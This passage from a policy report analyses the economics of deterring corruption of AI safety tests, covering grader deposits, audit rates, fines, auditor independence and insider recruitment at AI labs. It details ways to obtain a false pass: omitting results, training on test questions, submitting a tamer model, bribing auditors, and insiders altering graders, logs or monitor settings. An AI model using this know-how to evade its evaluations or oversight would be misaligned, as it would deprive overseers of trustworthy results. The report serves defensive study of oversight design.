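Two conflicting signatures are conclusive, but a false verdict is harder to prove because "this model is safe enough to release" is a judgement. An accident months later might show that the graders were wrong without showing that they lied. If reviewers mistakenly took honest graders' deposits just 2 per cent of the time, each grader would expect to lose $17,000 per report. Graders would then want that much more in pay or fail any model that seemed at all doubtful. Even Polymarket's questions, which are much simpler, have needed 1,549 clarifications from their creators,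 by Nechepurenko's count.

Deposits are therefore better suited to statements that someone else can check, such as that the graders ran every listed test and reported all the results. An outside evaluator could rerun a sample. If a test has 500 independent tasks and the model passes about half of them, two honest runs would differ by more than 10 percentage points only about once in 600 comparisons. A gap that large would justify an investigation, though forfeiture should probably require further evidence, such as altered logs. The deposits must stay locked until the checking ends.

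Outside checking also weakens conditional bribes. Suppose each grader forfeits an $850,000 deposit only for disagreeing with the majority. The attacker can promise slightly more than that to anyone who votes "pass" and is outvoted. At most five people could collect, so the attacker needs about $4.25 million in reserve and expects to pay none of it. But if an outside reviewer can prove that a pass was false, the six who voted for it lose their deposits even though they won the vote. The attacker would have to pay them $5.1 million in compensation, which is more than the $5 million prize.

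Liu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for prediction markets, in which anyone can post a bond to send a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer. In their simulations, rewards of at most about $480 per question attracted enough voters for 99 per cent of the markets that could be secured, even when checking was relatively expensive, at an average of $4 per voter for each question. Evaluating a frontier model takes far more work, so the rewards would have to be much larger.

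Liu and colleagues tested their scheme on historical data, not with live voters or AI evaluators. The closest AI systems are the agent markets that Sun and colleagues surveyed. Those markets limit the acceptance of bad work only in a restricted form, if at all. A developer could start with a small trial, for example by asking evaluators for $5,000 deposits on tests whose correct results an outside firm already knows. It could then count how many evaluators agree to take part and how often an honest one loses money.

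## Setting audit rates, penalties and auditors' pay

A developer can get a false pass on its own safety test without bribing anyone, by leaving out the worst results, training the model on the test questions or submitting a tamer version than the one it plans to sell. These methods cost little, so almost all of its cost of corruption is what it would lose if caught. To deter it, outside auditors must be likely to notice the cheating, and the penalties must be large enough to matter.

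### The audit rate that deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else.

Let G be a developer's profit from a false pass that nobody detects, F the loss it suffers if someone does, and p the chance of detection. Suppose that a developer that gets caught also misses out on the profit, perhaps because it has to withdraw the model before selling any of it. Cheating then brings in (1 − p)G on average and costs pF, so it doesn't pay when

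p ≥ G ÷ (G + F).

Someone must catch at least half of all false passes if F equals G, but only one in ten if F is nine times G.

Becker's own equation requires a higher probability of detection, because his offender keeps the income from the offence and pays the punishment out of it. The cheater gains G whether or not he is caught, so p must be at least G/F. If the penalty F is smaller than G, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. AI developers could easily be in this position, since an auditor who uncovers a false pass a year after release can't undo a year of sales.

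The chance of detection, p, is also lower than the share of releases that auditors examine, because auditors miss some false passes. If they examine half of all releases and would notice 40 per cent of false passes, p is only 20 per cent. Examining every release would raise p to 40 per cent, and after that audits could raise it further only by becoming more accurate. Other sources of detection also raise p. If audits would catch 20 per cent of false passes and there is a separate 10 per cent chance that an employee reports one, p is 28 per cent.

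### Fines under current law

The largest fines come from the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to providers that intentionally or negligently breach the Act's duties for these models, give misleading answers to the Commission's questions, or refuse it access to a model it wants to evaluate.

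California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It penalizes large developers that fail to publish the required safety documents, mislead the public about catastrophic risks, fail to report serious incidents or break their own published safety rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

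New York's RAISE Act covers much the same conduct but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawmakers cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million before they became enforceable.

The table shows the effect these maximum fines would have if a false pass were worth $500 million to a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion. Both figures are invented, and the example assumes that the fine and any lost profit are the developer's only losses.

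| Law | Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer loses the profit | Detection needed if it keeps the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 99.8% | No rate is enough |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 99.4% | No rate is enough |
| New York's original version, repeat violation | $30 million | 94.3% | No rate is enough |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 25% | 33% |

A state could count one deception as several violations, but New York would need to prove about 500 violations to match the EU's maximum fine. If the Commission fined the developer a tenth of that maximum, or $150 million, the required audit rate would rise from 25 to 77 per cent.

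A fine based on turnover has the advantage of growing with the company. Under the assumptions used earlier, a developer of this size could gain between $100 million and $1.2 billion by avoiding a delay. The EU's maximum fine would deter that at detection rates of 6 to 44 per cent, depending on the gain. A turnover-based fine works less well for a start-up whose valuation is very high relative to its sales. If turnover is $1 billion and a false pass would add $500 million to the owners' wealth, a 3 per cent fine is $30 million and the detection rate must again be about 94 per cent.

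The state laws have another gap. They punish false statements, missing reports and broken commitments, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies are often vague about how well their safeguards work. The EU law goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

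Detection could improve in New York, where the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). But no realistic unit could catch 99.8 per cent of false passes, so the state fines alone can't deter a gain of this size.

### Losses beyond the fine

Volkswagen's experience suggests that the fine may be the smaller part of F. After US authorities found that the company had cheated on emissions tests, it agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

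AI developers' customers may find it harder to get compensation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws both rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's law has no equally explicit bar. Someone harmed by a model might still sue for negligence, and investors might sue over misleading statements. But a victim would usually have to show that the false pass led to the harm, which is much harder than showing that a particular car broke an emissions limit.

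Losing access to a market could cost more than any of these fines. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In New York, a bill from late October 2026 would let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A withdrawal also makes the developer more likely to lose the profit from cheating, which moves the developer from the last column of the table to the one before.

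Reputational damage is the hardest loss to estimate. Customers might leave a developer that faked a safety test, or they might stay because its model is still the best. Brundage and colleagues also warn that bad publicity about safety incidents could encourage developers to hide them and assessors to soften their criticism. Large reputational damage could therefore raise F but lower p.

Suppose the developer in the example expects a $1 million fine, $99 million in legal costs and damages, and $400 million in lost business (again invented figures). F is then $500 million, and the detection rate must reach 50 per cent. If regulators also keep the model off the market long enough to cost the developer another $500 million, the required detection rate falls to 33 per cent. The other losses deter the developer far more than the fine does, but a regulator controls only some of them.

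### Why enormous fines are not enough

Under the formula, a 1 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a $500 million gain if the penalty were $49.5 billion. Becker found that if offenders care only about their average return, society can save money by making detection very rare and punishment very severe.

A company can't pay a penalty larger than what it has, so a developer worth $200 million risks at most that much, and deterring a $500 million gain would require a detection rate of at least 71 per cent. Its managers might even prefer to take the risk if the company would fail without the release. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of punishment usually had a greater effect than its severity, which he interprets as a sign that offenders like risk. Nobody knows whether executives at AI companies behave similarly.

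Becker also suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. They would have some reason to hesitate, because auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly accuse 1 per cent of the honest developers they audit, and each of those developers pays a $49.5 billion penalty, an honest developer loses an average of $495 million per audit and might do better to leave the market.

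Severe penalties for every offence also cause problems. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that punishments need to increase with the seriousness of the crime, or an offender has no reason to stop at a minor one. If exaggerating a test score carried the same ruinous fine as hiding a dangerous capability, a developer that did the first would have no added penalty to deter it from the second. A larger fine also increases what a guilty developer would pay an auditor to keep quiet.

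### Random audits

Game theorists have studied the contest between an inspector and someone who may cheat, in which the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. If developers never cheated, a regulator would stop auditing to save money, and developers would then gain by cheating. If developers always cheated, the regulator would audit everyone and the cheating would stop.

Suppose an audit costs c and catching a false pass is worth B to the regulator. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the chance of cheating is c/B. The developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of detection is G/(G + F), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and F is the fine. If audits cost $1 million and catching a false pass is worth $100 million, developers cheat 1 per cent of the time. A larger fine doesn't change that rate, because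 the regulator responds by auditing less.

A regulator can avoid this by committing to a detection rate in advance. If a law sets the rate slightly above G/(G + F) and funds the audits needed to achieve it, anyone who cheats should expect a net loss, even though the audits keep finding nothing. The commitment matters because a legislature that sees years of clean reports will be tempted to cut the budget.

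Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, considered an authority that has to rely on people's own reports, as a tax office does. They found that it does best to audit at random, and to reward people when an audit confirms what they reported. If an honest developer receives a reward worth R after an audit, the required rate falls to

G ÷ (G + F + R).

For example, a regulator might promise the developer faster approval of its next model, a benefit worth $100 million. Combined with the $1 million fine, this would lower the required detection rate from 99.8 to 83 per cent.

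Frontier developers release so few models that a regulator could afford to audit them all. The auditors can then choose at random which results to check. Suppose a developer submits 200 test results, ten of them false, and an auditor reruns 20 at random. The auditor has a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. If only one is false, the chance is 10 per cent, and the auditor would have to rerun 50 results to raise it to 25 per cent. The auditor should draw the sample after the developer has submitted everything, because a developer that knows which results will be checked will take more care over those.

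### Keeping auditors honest

An auditor who finds a false pass has something to sell. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than a bribe was worth. If b is the bribe, q the chance that someone discovers it, and a corrupt enforcer who gets caught loses the bribe as well as the job, the job must be worth at least

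b × (1 − q) ÷ q

more than the alternative. With a $200,000 bribe and a 25 per cent chance of discovery, that comes to $600,000. An auditor with ten years left to work would need about $60,000 a year above the market rate, ignoring interest.

The extra pay deters corruption less as retirement approaches, because the enforcer has less of it left to lose. Becker and Stigler's solution was a pension that a corrupt enforcer would forfeit. They also suggested that enforcers pay to enter the job, which works much like the deposits in the previous section.

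High pay can protect against modest bribes, but a developer with $500 million at stake could offer $5 million. To deter that bribe, the auditor's job would have to be worth $15 million more than the alternative. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a similar problem, in which a supervisor sometimes obtains evidence against a worker and can hide it but not invent it. The employer can prevent a secret deal only by rewarding the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the worker could offer for hiding it.

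Secret payments are risky and inefficient, so a bribe is worth less to the auditor than it costs the developer. If an auditor values a hidden dollar at only 20 cents, a $500 million bribe is worth $100 million to the auditor, which is still far more than any regulator would pay for one honest report. Tirole's assumption that supervisors can't invent evidence is doubtful for AI tests, because an auditor could make a safe model look dangerous by choosing unfair prompts. Rewarding auditors for accuracy would therefore be safer than rewarding them for finding failures.

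AI auditors are more likely to be tempted by a developer's goodwill than by a secret payment. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, which may discourage them from reporting unwelcome findings. They think making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluation firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer and expects the relationship to last five more years. Failing the developer's model would put $1.5 million at risk. If the firm could lose its accreditation, worth $10 million, for giving a false pass, the chance of detection must be at least 15 per cent to deter it. The firm has this incentive even if nobody offers it a bribe. The simplest remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from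 the developer, so that the firm has no future business to lose.

### What happened in Gujarat and Indonesia

The best test of that remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, at 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

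Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the cuts mostly at the worst polluters.

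Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The old results were therefore due more to incentives than to incompetence or a few dishonest people. But the experiment introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. A regulator that adopted only one of them shouldn't expect the full 80 per cent improvement.

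Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of more audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4 per cent. To measure theft, Olken's team compared what each village claimed to have spent with the likely cost of its road. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials in them, and the team surveyed local prices and wages.

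The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by roughly a third, from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. The auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which rarely proved theft, so the chance of punishment was much lower than the 100 per cent chance of an audit. Some of the corruption also changed form, as more relatives of project officials got jobs on the roads. A developer under audit might similarly stop faking its public tests but take more risks with models that it uses only internally.

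A later experiment in Gujarat gives another reason not to judge a system by its audit rate. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of official inspections at some factories, with the extra visits assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly. The regulator had already been visiting the factories it suspected most, and the paper estimates that those visits reduced pollution at least three times as much as the same number of random ones. An AI regulator should probably set a minimum rate of random audits for every developer and keep some auditors free to follow up suspicions.

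### What AI audits can catch

Olken's result is worrying for AI because most existing audits would catch little deliberate cheating. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He and his colleagues define four levels of assurance, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors get | Rough cost | Deliberate cheating they could miss |
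|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
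| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. At AAL-1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. If they noticed a deliberate false pass 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure), auditing every release would still leave p at 5 per cent. That is too low to deter cheating for the $500 million gain, even with the EU's maximum fine.

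The main obstacle to doing better is that the higher levels need techniques that don't fully exist yet, such as tamper-proof records of how a company uses its computers. Money is less of an obstacle, since several million dollars a year is very little compared with $500 million. In January 2026, the authors thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

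Some improvements are available sooner. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which would expose a developer that submitted a tamer version. Auditors can also run their tests where the developer can't watch, so that it doesn't learn the questions. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

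### Who chooses, pays and re-checks AI auditors

AI companies still choose most of their outside evaluators, usually under confidential contracts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sees outside assessments as a complement to a company's own safety work. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the EU AI Act and its code of practice as calling for independent auditors. The code asks signatories to undergo outside evaluation, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

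Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. A law the governor signed in July 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must also sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest.

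| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois law | Brundage and colleagues' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | Standard contract terms, to discourage shopping for a favourable auditor |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | Someone other than the developer at AAL-3 |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers who repeat some measurements | The state receives a redacted report | A national body that inspects audits and can revoke accreditation |

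The Illinois rules would prevent an open bribe or a success fee, but Gujarat's factories show what can happen when a company picks and pays its own auditor. The penalties are also weak. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A first fine could cost less than an AAL-2 audit. Most large companies would presumably rather not break the law so openly, but the fine gives them little additional reason to comply.

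New York's proposed law would replace some of this private arrangement with state-licensed examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident got limited access and only a few days. Licensing would help with this only if it gave examiners the right to see what they asked for. It also wouldn't make examiners independent if developers could still choose among them.

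Paying auditors centrally looks affordable. If developers released 60 models a year and each audit cost $1 million, a levy would have to raise $60 million, or 0.06 per cent of the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026. Insurers could also pay, and they have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they would care mainly about the losses they cover, and a catastrophe could be far larger than any policy. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular system because there is so little evidence about which works best.

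Random assignment is harder to copy because there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. Many organisations also specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research tests for deception. A random draw for one kind of test might have only two or three qualified evaluators to choose from, and a developer could keep on good terms with all of them.

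The small market also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be that many willing to pay. Experts also often own shares in these developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them.

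Back-checks don't need a large pool, so they are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to introduce first. A regulator could keep a copy of each model and, after the first evaluator has reported, choose 50 of the 200 results for a second evaluator to rerun. A firm that had falsified even one result would face a 25 per cent chance of having it re-checked. If the re-check exposed the falsehood, the firm's expected loss would be a quarter of its $10 million accreditation, or $2.5 million. That is enough to outweigh $1.5 million in future business, which requires a 15 per cent chance, but not a secret payment of $20 million from a developer.

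## Making insiders at AI laboratories costly to recruit

A developer's own staff work on its pipeline every day, while an outside auditor sees it for only a few weeks. An insider already has permission to change the result, so an attacker who recruits one doesn't have to break into the network or fool the monitor. Recruiting an employee or contractor may therefore be the easiest way to subvert the pipeline, even when it has strong technical defences.

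In their July 2026 report on protecting AI research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods of attack. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in how a company manages its staff as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. These ratings may overstate the danger to oversight, because an insider can leak ideas just by talking but has to change something to corrupt a test, which can leave a trace.

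### Who could change a result

Quite ordinary jobs can carry this power.

| Role | What the person could change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Test questions, grading code or reported scores | Someone else rerunning the test |
| Training engineer | Reward code or training data | A second engineer reviewing the change |
| System administrator | Logs, permissions or monitor settings | A copy of the logs that the administrator can't edit |
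| Alert reviewer | Whether an alert stops a model's work | A second reviewer |
| Contractor who rates answers | The ratings that become rewards | Other people rating the same answers |

An insider can also make an outsider's attack much cheaper. In the earlier example of poisoned training data, a filter raised the attacker's cost from $500 to $50,000. A training engineer could add the 250 documents after the filter has run, so the filter would add nothing to the cost.

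A single contractor usually has little influence. If 200 people rate answers and the developer assigns the answers at random, each person supplies about 0.5 per cent of the ratings and can't choose which answers to corrupt. A supervisor who writes the rating instructions could shift every rating, and so could an administrator at the supplier who can edit the ratings before delivery.

### What insiders have charged

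In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' details. The criminals wanted to use the details to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million. A lawsuit against TaskUs, a contractor that employed some of the agents, alleged that the criminals paid one of them $200 for each photograph of a customer's account.

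The gap between bribe and gain was even wider in Brazil. In July 2025, São Paulo police arrested an employee of C&M Software, which connects smaller financial institutions to the country's instant-payment system. Police said he had sold his login for 5,000 reais and then helped the thieves inside the system for another 10,000, or about $2,760 in total. The thieves took 541 million reais (roughly $100 million) from one client alone, about $36,000 for every dollar the insider received.

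Governments have sometimes paid much more. Moscow paid Aldrich Ames of the CIA about $2.5 million over nine years, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI about $1.4 million in cash, bank funds and diamonds. But in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig found that 80 per cent of American spies since 1990 had received no payment. Some acted out of loyalty to another country or resentment of their employer, and the authorities caught others before they were paid.

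These cases may not be typical, because we only know about insiders who got caught. Careful ones may charge more and never get caught, and people who turn down a bribe seldom make the news. A support agent also has much less to lose than an AI researcher with valuable shares.

Becker and Stigler's formula for enforcers' pay, rearranged, puts a number on that difference. If q is the chance that someone discovers the bribe and F is what the insider would then lose besides the bribe, the smallest bribe worth taking is

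q × F ÷ (1 − q).

Suppose q is 25 per cent (all figures here are invented). An engineer with $3 million in future pay and unvested stock at stake would want at least $1 million, while a contractor with $30,000 at stake might accept $10,000. Either bribe would be cheap for an attacker who stood to gain $50 million from a false result. Someone with large debts or a grievance might accept less than the formula gives, and many people would refuse any amount.

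### The recorder at OpenAI

A criminal case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge an insider's motives and methods. The case concerns secrets, and prosecutors have not alleged that anyone altered a test, log or training run.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and strategy. Staff found it around 30 September, plugged into a USB port behind a television and wrapped in toilet paper. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days.

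Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to use it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint alleges that he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that OpenAI security staff found a similar recorder that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. *The 'Sophisticated' Bug OpenAI Found in Its Conference Room Can Be Yours* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to analyse data from the first device and find a suspect. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

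The complaint identifies the recorder as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3 Sense, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* in Tom's Hardware. The widely reported $14 price comes from the manufacturer's online shop, and Amazon listed it for $24.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. They say his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of which may cover trade secrets (Pearl, 2026, *The Guy Accused of Bugging OpenAI Allegedly Captured Possible Trade Secrets*). If they are right, the recording began weeks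 before anyone found a device.

On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of stolen trade secrets or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing date.

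The $14 is a poor estimate of what such an operation costs, because nearly all of the cost to an employee is the risk of losing pay and stock and going to prison.

The case also suggests how stock can tie an employee to a company. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI initiative, and that he replied he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). This was a job offer rather than a bribe, but unvested stock can also deter an employee from taking a bribe if he would forfeit the stock for misconduct. That deterrent weakens as the stock vests.

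### Requiring several people to agree

A developer can make recruitment much more expensive by requiring several people to approve any change to a test, grader or monitor. Let B be the bribe each person wants, r the chance that a person reports the approach, and k the number of people the attacker needs. One attempt costs kB. If each person decides independently and a single report stops the attempt, it succeeds with probability (1 − r)^k. An attacker who pays everyone in advance and can try again with new people should expect to spend

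kB ÷ (1 − r)^k

for each success. The table shows the result for an invented bribe of $2 million per person.

| Chance that each person reports | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.2 million | $4.9 million | $8.2 million |
| 30% | $2.9 million | $8.2 million | $17.5 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $16 million | $48 million |

If each person approached has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, an attack that needs three people costs about six times as much as one that needs a single person. The attacker pays three bribes per attempt, and only about a third of attempts succeed, compared with 70 per cent when one person is enough.

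The $17.5 million figure depends on the attacker paying everyone approached. If the attacker approached people one at a time and stopped at the first report, the expected cost would fall to $12.8 million. If all three agreed to be paid only after the attack succeeded, the expected cost would be $6 million, though they would have to trust a criminal to pay them.

Friendships among approvers also reduce the cost. Suppose the first recruit brings in two close friends, each with only a 5 per cent chance of reporting. An attempt then succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and the expected cost is $9.5 million. A developer could choose approvers from different teams, but people who work on the same pipeline for years will often become friends anyway.

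An attacker may also use threats. If the attacker spent $50,000 each on research and surveillance to blackmail two of the three employees, and bribed the third, the outlay would fall to about $6.1 million, assuming the chance of a report stayed the same. But a threatened employee may be too frightened to report, or may be more willing to go to the police than someone who has just received $2 million.

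The most serious weakness is that three approvals may not require three people. If colleagues share a login, or one administrator can approve changes in other people's names, the cost falls back to $2.9 million. The same happens if the second and third approvers routinely approve changes without reading them. A developer can test for this by occasionally submitting faulty but harmless changes and counting how many are approved.

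The risk of arrest helps the defender. If a report leads to an arrest that costs the attacker the equivalent of $10 million, the attacker needs to gain at least $7.1 million to justify approaching one person, and $36.6 million to justify approaching three. An intelligence officer working from abroad may not fear arrest, but a failed attempt still warns the developer. If that warning raised the chance of a report from 30 to 50 per cent, each success through three people would cost $48 million.

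Extra approvals take up staff time. If two additional engineers each spend half an hour on every change at $200 an hour, reviewing 10,000 changes a year costs $2 million. Reviewing only the 500 that affect tests, rewards or monitors costs $100,000. Approvals also cause delays. If a change needs three approvers and each is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent of changes would have to wait. The developer needs a way to handle emergencies, preferably one that lets a single person shut a model down but requires more than one to switch off its monitor.

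### What the other defences cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information and systems their work requires, as the main way to protect research ideas. Secrets are safer when few people can read them. Oversight needs a slightly different version that limits who can change test results but lets many people read them, because any reader might notice a mistake. For example, a developer could let only four engineers edit its grading code but let all its researchers see every change. Test questions are an exception, since leaking them can be enough to corrupt the result.

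The burden rises steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already take most of the measures at the first two levels. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and separate networks, which a company can probably manage without fundamentally changing how it works. The top two may require government help and years of preparation. For oversight, a developer could reserve measures this demanding for the few systems that produce its most valuable results.

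Tamper-evident logs are much cheaper. An administrator who improperly closes an alert might also delete the record of it. To make such changes detectable, the software gives each entry a hash calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An administrator could recalculate all of them, so the developer should send the latest hash to an outside firm every hour. The administrator could then rewrite at most the past hour's entries without leaving evidence. The log can't stop someone from recording a false result, and it only helps if someone checks it.

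Vetting can catch applicants who lie about their identity or employment history, but it is much worse at predicting who will take a bribe. Suppose five people in a company of 5,000 would accept one, and a screening programme flags 80 per cent of them but also 2 per cent of everyone else (all invented figures). It would flag four of the five, along with about 100 innocent people. Checking the access logs of everyone flagged might be reasonable, but dismissing them all would not be.

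Encouraging people to report recruitment attempts is probably a better investment. The table above shows how much the chance of a report matters when an attacker needs three people. A developer could offer, say, $100,000 for reporting a genuine attempt, and pay only after investigators confirmed that an outsider was behind it, so that friends couldn't stage one. Staff also need to know that they can report blackmail without losing their jobs over whatever the blackmailer has discovered. Contractors need the same protection, and a way to reach the developer directly in case the attacker is their supervisor.

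Fair treatment reduces resentment and gives people more to lose, but higher pay alone is an expensive deterrent. Paying 500 raters an extra $5,000 a year would cost $2.5 million a year. If each expected to stay for two years, this would raise the minimum bribe per rater by only about $3,300. Having other people re-rate a sample of answers could raise it more. If that increased the chance of discovery from 25 to 50 per cent, the minimum bribe for the contractor in the earlier example would rise from $10,000 to $30,000.

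### Insider programmes at AI companies

AI companies have begun hiring people who know how foreign governments recruit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

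The companies have also changed their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces", and keeps meeting rooms for visitors apart from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that people have applied for jobs there under false identities, and that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it carries out strict vetting and monitors for insider risk. None of the three companies appears to have said what its programme costs or how much it would raise the price an adversary pays to recruit an employee.

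Most of these measures protect secrets. A locked building keeps visitors away from researchers' screens, but it won't stop an engineer who works inside from changing a grader. Former intelligence officers could help with that problem too, for example by posing as recruiters and offering staff fake bribes. The share of people who reported the approach would give the developer an estimate of r, which it otherwise has to guess. But such tests could badly damage trust, so the developer should tell staff in advance that they may happen, and shouldn't fire anyone for failing one.

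### Privacy, openness and whistleblowing

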